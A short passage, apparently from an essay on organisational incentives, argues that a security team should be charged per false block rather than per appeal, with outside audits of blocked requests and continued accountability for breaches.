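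The charge to the security team should depend on the number of false blocks rather than the number of appeals. Otherwise the team could reduce its bill by making the appeal form longer, and it would pay nothing when people abandoned their work instead of appealing. Someone outside the team could estimate the number of false blocks by checking a random sample of blocked requests each month, sampling more heavily from small groups. The team must also remain accountable for breaches. If it paid for false blocks but not for thefts, it would have the same reason as a local approver to let too much through.
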